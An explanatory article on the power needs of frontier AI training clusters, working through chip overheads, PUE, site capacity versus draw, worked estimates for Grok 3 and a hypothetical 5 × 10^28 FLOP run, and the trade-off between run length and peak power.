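# Power requirements of gigawatt-scale frontier training clusters

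## What a training run is and how its power is measured

A training run is the continuous computation that turns an untrained neural network into a finished AI model. The run adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, step by step until the model performs well. Frontier models, such as recent versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, come from the runs that use the most computation at a given time. Each of these runs uses a large computing cluster, and the electricity to power it, for months.

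The power these runs need has grown fast. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cluster used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, drew 22 megawatts (MW), and that the largest runs of 2025 drew roughly 100 to 150 MW each. It forecasts that a single run will need several gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) in 2030. One gigawatt would serve around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and a few data center campuses have already reached about that size.

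### What the chips do for months

Developers train a language model in two phases. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of mostly human-written text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment a little more likely next time. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* describes the data for a modern model as a significant share of all the text on the internet.

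In the second phase of a training run, reinforcement learning, the model practises on problems such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. It produces many attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes up much of the chips' time. Pretraining took most of the computation until recently, as EPRI notes, but reinforcement learning has taken a growing share. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, the two phases received equal amounts of computation. That figure comes from a second-hand summary, TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of the exact split.

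The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of elementary arithmetic operations it involves, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Ostrovsky gives around 10<sup>26</sup> for a recent frontier model. Grok 4 took about five times that. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and it doesn't have enough memory for the job.

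Data center chips are much faster than a tablet, but a single one is still far too slow to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that was then the standard chip for AI training. A single H100 would have needed 28,000 years. A cluster of 100,000, the number xAI used for the previous model, Grok 3, would finish in 2,460 hours, or a little over 100 days. It is unclear how many chips xAI used for Grok 4, since it was doubling the cluster at about that time. But 100 days is a realistic length, since EPRI finds that the longest runs now exceed it.

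The chips also have to work at the same time. In pretraining, groups of chips process different slices of the data using the same version of the weights, then combine their results into one correction, which must be ready before the next step can begin. A developer therefore needs the whole cluster at once, with fast links between the chips and enough electricity to run them all together, and cannot do the work piecemeal on idle chips around the world.

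### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A cluster that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 megawatt-hours, or one gigawatt-hour (GWh). News reports often confuse units of power with units of energy, such as GW and GWh, because they look so alike.

Grok 4 shows how they connect. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 2.03 for the other hardware in the cluster and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and takes three quarters of the result, because average draw in training is typically about three quarters of the peak. That comes to nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Over 246 million chip-hours the total is about 310 GWh. If the run lasted 2,460 hours, the average power was

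310 GWh ÷ 2,460 hours ≈ 126 MW.

A run's total energy use determines its fuel bill and emissions, while its power draw determines how large a grid connection or how many gas turbines the site needs. Power is the harder of the two to supply, because a utility must meet the full 126 MW when the site needs it and cannot deliver the same energy more slowly over the following year.

Comparisons with everyday consumption depend on which energy uses are counted. Ostrovsky likens the 310 GWh used for Grok 4's final training to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That counts all the energy the US economy uses per person, including petrol, heating fuel and industry. The same 310 GWh would supply household electricity to about 29,000 homes for a year, at the 29 kilowatt-hours a day that Ostrovsky gives for an average American home.

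### From the chip to the whole facility

An operator has to supply much more power for each chip than the chip is rated for. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. EPRI calculates that in a large cluster the figure rises to around 1,500 watts per chip, more than twice the chip's rating.

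The electrical capacity that all of this computing hardware needs is the site's IT power. Facility power adds the rest of the building's load: the cooling plant, losses in converting the electricity, lighting. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power.

A PUE of 1 would mean every watt entering the site reached the computers. Operators usually report an average over a year, and Google's was 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. The peak matters more for sizing a power supply, since cooling draws the most power on hot afternoons. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore uses a peak PUE, the ratio of the site's total power capacity to the capacity of its computers. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest computing operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

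The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon is a hyperscaler, so the default applies:

1,037 MW × 1.2 ≈ 1,244 MW, or about 1.24 GW of facility power.

The same campus can be called a 1.0 GW site or a 1.2 GW site, depending on whether the writer counts only the IT equipment or the whole facility. With a PUE of 1.4, the difference would double to 0.4 GW.

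Figures like these are estimates by outsiders. When Epoch's researchers know how many chips a site holds, they multiply that number by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for the remaining computing equipment. More often they don't know, so they count the chillers or cooling towers in satellite images, measure the fans, and infer how much computing hardware the equipment could cool. This second method can produce large errors. When the team mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Permits and company statements help catch such errors. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power, and the team settled on 147 MW.

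Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW. Cooling equipment is little help in estimating power there, because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a campus that cools its halls directly with air and has no external cooling equipment to count. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with Epoch AI's assessment that seven buildings, with 398 MW of IT power, were operational at the time.

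Epoch has also published two figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer campus in Memphis, Tennessee: 946 MW in its November ranking and 1,246 MW in another description of its data. They differ by a factor of 1.3, which is within the stated error, but New Carlisle is the larger site under the first figure and Colossus 2 is larger under the second. A difference of 20 or 30% between two campuses in such a list is therefore very weak evidence that one is larger than the other.

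### Capacity and draw

These site figures are all capacities, meaning the most power a site can take. The draw, which is the power a site takes at a given moment, is usually lower because chips wait for data or for one another, some are under repair, and demand from users varies with the time of day. The three-quarters ratio in the Grok 4 estimate is one measure of the gap. Another source that EPRI cites puts the average consumption of AI servers at around 70% of their rated capacity.

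Epoch AI compares the largest campuses to San Diego, which uses about 800 MW on average. That figure should be compared with a data center's average power use, not its capacity. If New Carlisle also ran at three quarters of its capacity, its 1.24 GW of facility power would fall to about 930 MW, which is still more than San Diego uses. The same caution applies to industry totals. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand, but only if they all ran at full power at the same time.

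Planned capacity is a separate measure. Epoch projects that New Carlisle will reach 1,925 MW of IT power in 2028. Announcements of new campuses tend to lead with the final planned figure, years before the equipment exists.

### One run, one site, one developer

A power figure for AI training can refer to a single run, a site, or everything a developer uses. These quantities can differ by a factor of ten, and much of the confusion about gigawatt-scale training comes from mistaking one for another.

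The power of a training run is the power drawn by the chips working on it, wherever they are, plus their share of cooling and losses. EPRI's estimate of 100 to 150 MW is for this quantity.

A site is one or more data center buildings close together. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is less than 10 km apart, and it does not require a network between the buildings. A site's capacity limits the run it can host alone, but one run rarely fills it. Lee (2025) calculated, in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that in December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta had enough computing power for 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Several companies may also share a site. In a passage of its 2026 stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, wrote that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and selling capacity there and at the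 older Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

A developer's fleet is all the computing capacity it owns or rents. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and, since May 2026, all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 340 MW. Together the two sites have nearly 1.4 GW of IT power, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. That total overstates the power used to train one version of Claude. New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, an Amazon system that spanned three states in October 2025, as *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported from an unnamed source. Most of its chips were answering users' requests (inference). Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when requests increased. Experiments and abandoned models also use a large part of any developer's fleet.

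A headline about the launch of Colossus 2 contained nearly all of these confusions. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", in a post that 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reproduces. The news site Teslarati used the headline *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*. A reader would reasonably conclude that xAI was now training a model with a gigawatt of power.

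The site was much smaller than that. SpaceX's filing gives about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes to mean the servers alone. It multiplies this by 1.14 to include the other computing equipment and estimates 239 MW of IT power in January. With the default peak PUE of 1.4, facility power comes to about 335 MW, close to the 350 MW of cooling capacity that 3DTested's article reports from satellite images. Even if the true facility power were 1.4 times higher, the site would be below half a gigawatt. Musk may have meant the power supply he expected to have within months, but his post described the cluster as operational.

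Colossus 2 later approached a gigawatt, with an estimated 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in June. The headline was then roughly true of the site, but a gigawatt was still the wrong figure for the Grok 5 run, which had to share the site with Anthropic's work from June.

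## Converting a training compute target into gigawatts

A developer planning a new model usually has a target for training compute, the total number of operations in the run, long before it has a building for the chips. Converting that target into a power requirement takes four more numbers: the length of the run, the peak speed of one chip, the share of that speed the chips will reach, and the power the facility needs per chip.

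### From operations to watts

Dividing the training compute by the length of the run in seconds gives the useful rate, the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that the cluster must sustain on average.

The cluster has to be capable of a much higher rate than that. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. They also repeat some calculations to save the memory needed to store the results, and they lose work when hardware fails. Model FLOP utilization (MFU), or utilization for short, is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model requires. EPRI puts it at 30 to 40% for typical training runs. Epoch AI's October 2025 report *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a wider range, 17 to 55%, for the models in Epoch AI's database. Dividing the useful rate by utilization gives the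 peak rate the developer has to buy.

The manufacturer publishes the peak FLOP/s of a single chip. Dividing the cluster's peak rate by that figure gives the number of chips, and multiplying by the facility power per chip gives the power of the run. In one line:

facility power = training compute × facility power per chip ÷ (run length × utilization × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Utilization is different from the ratio of power draw to capacity, which is about three quarters during training. A chip at 30% utilization draws far more than 30% of its rated power because it also uses electricity to fetch data, exchange results and repeat calculations, none of which counts toward utilization. Because the formula uses maximum power figures, it gives a capacity, and the run's average draw would be lower.

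Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any input changes the result by the same factor. If utilization is half what the developer expected, the run needs twice the power or twice the time.

### Why a 1,200-watt chip needs almost three kilowatts

Facility power per chip is the least obvious input. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common system for training in 2025 and 2026, is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The rack's nominal power is 132 kilowatts, or 1,833 watts per GPU, of which the GPU itself accounts for about 1,200.

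In December 2025, Epoch AI broke down the peak power of a data center full of such racks. It used three multipliers. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, all the computing equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility needs 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment. Multiplied together they come to 2.44, so the GPUs take about 41% of the total. Applied to a 1,200-watt GPU, the multipliers give these figures:

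| Where the power goes | Watts per GPU | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU | 1,200 | 41% |
| Rest of the server: ordinary processors, storage, links between the chips | 636 | 22% |
| Other computing equipment: switches between servers, management computers | 257 | 9% |
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 837 | 29% |
| Whole facility | 2,930 | 100% (rounded) |

The first two multipliers come from Nvidia's specifications and a reference design, but SpaceX's filing allows a comparison with a real data center. According to the filing, as quoted by Epoch AI, the 210 MW of the first cluster at Colossus 2 powered about 110,000 GB200 processors, or 1,909 watts each. This is within about 4% of the rack specification.

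The same division shows that SpaceX's filing counts single GPUs, although a GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs. If the filing counted modules, each GPU would have only 955 watts for itself and its share of the server, which is less than the GPU's own rating. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually count single GPUs too, and mistaking such a figure for a count of modules would double the estimated size of the cluster.

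The facility multiplier is much less certain. Epoch AI's 1.4 is an average of two figures, 1.44 from an Uptime Institute survey of large data centers and 1.35 from an estimate for AI data centers by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Operators with efficient cooling have lower multipliers. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that GPUs use 50 to 60% of the energy in hyperscale data centers, well above Epoch AI's 41%. Much of the gap comes from cooling. Replacing 1.4 with 1.2, Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers, raises the GPU share to 48%, and using Google's annual average of 1.09 raises it to 53%. Ritchie's estimate is also a share of energy over time, whereas Epoch AI's is a share of peak power.

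Older chips have a similar overhead. For the H100, Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate used multipliers of 2.03 and 1.2, whose product is also 2.44. A 700-watt H100 therefore needs about 1,700 watts of facility power. EPRI uses a somewhat lower figure, 1,500 watts, and the difference affects the next calculation.

### Grok 3 as a check on the method

The formula can be tested on Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. EPRI gives a training compute of roughly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a possible training time of around 120 days, at least 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of around 150 MW. Given the compute and training time, the formula should produce the number of H100s and the peak capacity.

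A run of 120 days lasts 10.4 million seconds, so the useful rate is

4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP ÷ 10.4 million seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

An H100 has a peak of 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format at the time. At 40% utilization, xAI would have needed 97,000 chips, which would have required 146 MW at 1,500 watts each. At 30% utilization, it would have needed 130,000 chips and 195 MW. The real cluster is close to the first result. If it had exactly 100,000 chips, its utilization would have been 39%, near the top of EPRI's typical range.

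So the method works to within about a third, but the inputs are too uncertain to support a more precise conclusion. Epoch AI warns that its compute estimates for xAI's next model depend largely on the company's public statements, which are often vague, and the same is probably true of Grok 3. If the estimate of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> drew on the number of chips and the length of the run, the check is partly circular.

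The 120-day duration is also uncertain. The cluster came online at the start of September 2024, and Musk announced the end of pretraining in early January, so 120 days is about the longest the run could have lasted on the full cluster. If it took only 90 days, reaching 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have required about 52% utilization, close to the highest in Epoch AI's database. That is possible, but somewhat lower training compute would explain a short run just as well.

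Estimates differ even for the power of the finished cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the site, Colossus 1, had 139 MW of IT power when its first 100,000 H100s were running. The whole facility would then draw 167 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 195 MW at the 1.4 that Epoch AI usually assumes for a company like xAI. EPRI's figure of 150 MW allows only 8% overhead beyond the computing equipment, which seems low for a converted appliance factory in Memphis. Facility estimates therefore range from 150 to 195 MW, a 30% uncertainty in the power of the run used to test the method.

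### A run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP

The second example is a hypothetical run 100 times the size of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which only 4 trillion are active for any given piece of text. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, the short fragments into which software divides text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. That gives

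6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP,

or about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>. For comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model with published training details at the time, had 288 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. The power calculation uses only the product. A model with half as many active parameters and twice as much text would need the same number of gigawatts.

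Epoch AI allows 100 days and assumes 30% utilization. A GB200 rack has a peak of 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> per GPU. For the power per chip, Epoch AI adds 10% to the rack's 132 kilowatts for other computing equipment and multiplies by a PUE of 1.35. The result is 196 kilowatts per rack, or 2,720 watts per GPU. The steps are then:

- Useful rate: 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s
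- Peak rate: 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s
- Chips: 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.9 million GPUs
- Facility power: 3.9 million × 2,720 watts ≈ 10.5 GW

Epoch AI's figures are slightly smaller, at 51,000 racks, 3.7 million GPUs and 10 GW, because it starts with 10 GW, calculates how much training that power would support, and rounds the result from 4.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> up to 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>. The choice of overheads matters a little more than the rounding. The same GPUs need 11.3 GW with the multipliers from the December breakdown, or 9.7 GW if the PUE is changed to a hyperscaler's 1.2.

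The cluster's peak rate would be well above the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s that Epoch AI estimated for all the AI chips in use in 2025, and the racks alone would cost about $150 billion. Epoch AI spreads the chips over 23 sites, but the conversion from compute to power would be the same for a single site.

As a rule of thumb based on the example, one gigawatt of facility power supports about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days on GB200 racks, nearly ten times the compute used to train Grok 4.

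### How far the answer moves

Ten gigawatts is only as good as the assumptions about utilization, number format and chips. The table changes them while holding the run at 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and 100 days. (A longer run would need less power, but that choice has costs of its own.)

| Chips | Arithmetic | Utilization | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 8-bit | 55% | 5.7 GW |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 40% | 7.9 GW |
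| GB200 | 8-bit | 30% | 10.5 GW |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 17% | 18.5 GW |
| GB200 | 16-bit | 30% | 21 GW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 30% | 16.6 GW |
| H100 | 16-bit | 30% | 33 GW |

Utilization alone changes the power requirement by a factor of three across the range in Epoch AI's database. Most of that range probably doesn't apply to a run of this size, since a developer spending $150 billion on racks has a strong incentive to tune its software first. Even so, raising utilization from 30% to 40% reduces the requirement by 2.6 GW, more than twice the facility power of New Carlisle.

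Utilization may also be lower than in the past. Epoch AI models a run that consists entirely of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the chips generate long texts one token at a time and may spend much of their time reading weights from memory instead of calculating. If so, the same training compute would need more chips and more power.

Number formats have an even larger effect. A computer can store a number with more or fewer binary digits, as a person can write pi as 3.14159 or 3.14. Modern AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers at the same rated power. In theory, switching from 16 to 8 bits halves the power a run needs.

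EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling from 8-bit training, because the less precise numbers can make training less effective and the chips may reach a smaller share of their higher peak. EPRI wrote in August 2025 that most recent models had used 16-bit training, although DeepSeek and Nvidia had each trained a model at least partly in 8-bit. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. Even these runs usually do some of the work at higher precision. In the 10 GW example, the chips add up their corrections to the weights in 16-bit form.

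The format also changes what a utilization figure means, which makes the 10 GW estimate look somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI justifies its 30% by citing earlier runs, but most of those used 16-bit arithmetic, so their utilization is a share of the lower, 16-bit peak. A chip at 30% of its 8-bit peak does as many operations per second as it would at 60% of its 16-bit peak, which is above the 17 to 55% range. The estimate therefore depends on getting most of the theoretical gain from 8-bit arithmetic. A developer that got none of it, and trained in 16-bit on GB200s at Grok 3's 39% utilization, would need about 16 GW. A mixture of formats should need between 10 and 16 GW.

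Nvidia's data sheets normally quote peak rates "with sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. These rates are double what most training runs can use. For example, the H100's headline 8-bit rate is 3.96 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but its rate without sparsity is 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Using the GB200's headline rate in the formula would give a power requirement of only 5 GW for the 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> run, which is too low.

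Newer chips reduce the power requirement. The B200, the basic GPU of the Blackwell generation, is rated at 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, but it does 127% more arithmetic, or around 60% more per watt. The gain is almost the same for whole facilities, so the run in the table needs 16.6 GW with H100s and 10.5 GW with GB200s. Epoch AI acknowledges that a 10 GW cluster would probably use better hardware than the GB200 by the time it was built. In that respect, its estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

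### Equal power, unequal compute

Since chips differ this much, a site's power is a poor guide to the size of the run it could host. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were the two largest campuses of 2026, and for a few weeks in October and November, New Carlisle had the most power while Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity. In late November, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents are the number of H100s that would match a site's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic.

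Colossus 2 had about 49% more computing capacity per watt of IT power than New Carlisle because it uses Nvidia's newer GB200s and GB300s, while New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimated that the nearly 500,000 chips on New Carlisle's first 398 MW were equivalent to 300,000 H100s, so each chip does about 0.6 times the arithmetic of an H100 and uses about 800 watts of IT power. A GPU at Colossus 2 uses around 2,150 watts but does 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100.

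Epoch AI updated its figures at the end of November, and Colossus 2 now leads in both power and computing capacity, with 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Abilene campus still has more computing capacity than New Carlisle, with about 20% less power. The following table uses the newest figures for these sites and adds three others. The last column shows the formula's result for the 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> run, again assuming 100 days and 30% utilization.

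| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | IT power for a 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | 20.5 GW |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | H100 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 719 | 13.5 GW |
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 | 12.4 GW |
| Colossus 2 | GB200, GB300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 | 8.2 GW |
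| Abilene | B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | 7.9 GW |
| Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,395 | 7.0 GW |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives the figures for Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, and for Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses Google's TPU chips. The same run would need nearly three times as much IT power on Huawei's chips as on Google's, so comparisons between American and Chinese data centers are especially sensitive to whether they use power or computing capacity. In early November, when Colossus 2 was still at 946 MW, Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. The 7% figure appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

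The last column assumes the same utilization for every chip, but utilization may vary with memory, network and software. A developer might also reasonably accept a lower peak arithmetic rate per watt in exchange for more memory or a lower price.

Cooling further complicates the comparison between New Carlisle and Colossus 2, because both rankings use IT power. With Epoch AI's peak PUEs, which are defaults rather than measurements, even the earlier Colossus 2 figure of 946 MW becomes 1.32 GW of facility power, more than New Carlisle's 1.24 GW. New Carlisle then loses its lead in power, and Colossus 2's advantage in computing capacity per watt shrinks from 49% to 28%.

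The difference in chip efficiency is more certain than either site's total. When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it infers the chip type and divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs. An error in the power estimate then changes the compute estimate in the same proportion, so compute per megawatt stays the same. A wrong guess about the chip type does change compute per megawatt, sometimes drastically. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI revised the mix of chips at Huawei's data center in Wuhu. Its estimate of the site's power barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimate of computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

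Chips can also change within a single campus. Epoch AI expects Amazon to fill 14 more buildings at New Carlisle with Trainium3 chips by March 2028, adding 888 MW of IT power and 928,000 H100-equivalents. The new buildings would have about 39% more computing capacity per megawatt than the first 16, so the campus would more than double its computing capacity with less than double the power.

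## The trade-off between a run's length and its peak power

The estimate of 10 GW for a run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP assumes that training takes 100 days. Over 200 days, half as many chips could do the same computation using 5 GW. Either run would use 24,000 GWh of energy.

| Run length | Facility power | GB200 GPUs | Cost of the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 20 GW | 7.4 million | $300 billion |
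| 100 days | 10 GW | 3.7 million | $150 billion |
| 200 days | 5 GW | 1.9 million | $75 billion |
| 270 days | 3.7 GW | 1.4 million | $56 billion |
| 365 days | 2.7 GW | 1.0 million | $41 billion |

A nine-month run would need about three times New Carlisle's facility power, compared with eight times for a 100-day run. The longer run would also save more than $90 billion on racks. Yet most developers of the largest models have stopped training at around 100 days.

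### Why a later start can be better

The standard explanation comes from a 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, which works out when an astronomer should delay a long calculation. It assumes that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computer should start today. One that would take 41 months finishes three months sooner if the astronomer waits a year and buys a faster machine.

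Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They fix the release date and ask when the run should start. In the simplest version, the developer has a fixed budget, buys all its chips on the day the run starts and keeps them to the end. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows smoothly at a rate *g*, so a run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T* gets

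compute per dollar = H<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gS</sup> × (T − S),

where H<sub>0</sub> is the speed a dollar buys at time zero. Starting a day later improves the chips by a fraction *g* of a day's progress, but it also removes one day from the run. If the run is long, losing a day matters little and waiting pays. If it is short, losing a day matters more than the better chips. The gain and the loss balance when the run's length is exactly 1/*g*.

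Chips alone improve too slowly for waiting to matter much. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years for computing speed per dollar, which makes *g* 0.281 a year and the best run length 3.6 years. But a developer that waits can also use better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation. The paper took the rate of algorithmic progress from an older estimate of a 44-fold gain over seven years, or 0.541 a year. Adding the two rates gives 0.822 and cuts the best length to 1.2 years, which is where the paper gets its headline ceiling of 14 to 15 months.

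Budgets have grown too, so a developer that waits may have more money to spend. The paper gives a best length for each combination:

| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms, budget | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware, budget | No | 9.1 months |
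| Hardware, algorithms, budget | No | 6.5 months |

A developer that can add chips mid-run has no reason to delay the start for a larger budget, because it can spend the new money during the run. The best length therefore returns to 3.6 years when the model includes only hardware and budgets. Better algorithms can still justify a delay, because the model assumes that the developer fixes its algorithms at the start. The 10.2-month case, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, suggests that the ceiling of 14 to 15 months is too high, because that ceiling leaves out the growth in budgets.

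Epoch AI later updated the calculation and now estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing speed per dollar by a factor of 1.35. These are continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30 a year, which add up to 1.40. The best run length is 1 ÷ 1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty is in how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year, and at sixfold it would be less than six months.

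### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI also lists the lengths of runs since 2010. These are some of the largest language models on the list:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 15 days |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 95 days |
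| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 90 days (EPRI: about 120) |

A few runs lasted much longer. Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, took 296 days in all but used less than 1% of GPT-4's training compute.

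Estimates of how fast training runs are lengthening depend on which models researchers count. EPRI gives 26% a year for notable models since 2010, while Epoch AI's newer figure, which excludes models fine-tuned from existing ones, is about 20%. Frontier runs have lengthened faster, by around 50% a year since 2018 among the ten largest models at any time, according to EPRI, and by 40% a year since 2020 among the five largest, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI extrapolates the 40% trend and expects runs to reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

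That date may be too early, because nearly all the growth in the table came before GPT-4. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, runs became six times longer in under three years. Over the next two years they barely changed, although training compute rose about 17-fold. Even if Grok 3 took 120 days, the growth since GPT-4 was only 13% a year. At the 10 to 20% a year that EPRI assumes in its forecast, a 100-day run in 2025 would not reach 8.6 months until 2030 or later. But Grok 3 is the last frontier model on the list, and developers may have lengthened their runs since.

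### What developers weigh in practice

Runs of 100 days are well below every limit in the paper, so something else must be keeping them short. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, compares the theory with 95 real runs. The longest took six months, which is within all but the shortest of those limits. But the developers did not seem to make the trade-off the theory describes. Their GPUs were on average two and a half years out of date and did about half as much computation per dollar as the best available, and shorter runs did not use better chips.

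One reason is that new generations of chips arrive only every one to two years, so a developer that delays a 100-day run by a month will usually buy the same chip. Another is that Sevilla and colleagues charge the whole purchase to a single model, but a real developer can use the same cluster afterward for its next model, for experiments or for serving users. Such reuse makes a short run on a large cluster cheaper than the theory implies, and encourages developers to use more power for less time.

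The theory also implies that a short run sacrifices fairly little computation. With the same deadline and chip budget, a 100-day run does 71% as much useful computation as a run of the optimal 8.6 months. It has only 38% as many days, but it starts 162 days later, when each dollar buys 1.86 times as much useful computation per day at Epoch AI's rates of progress. The developer also needs its chips for less than half as long.

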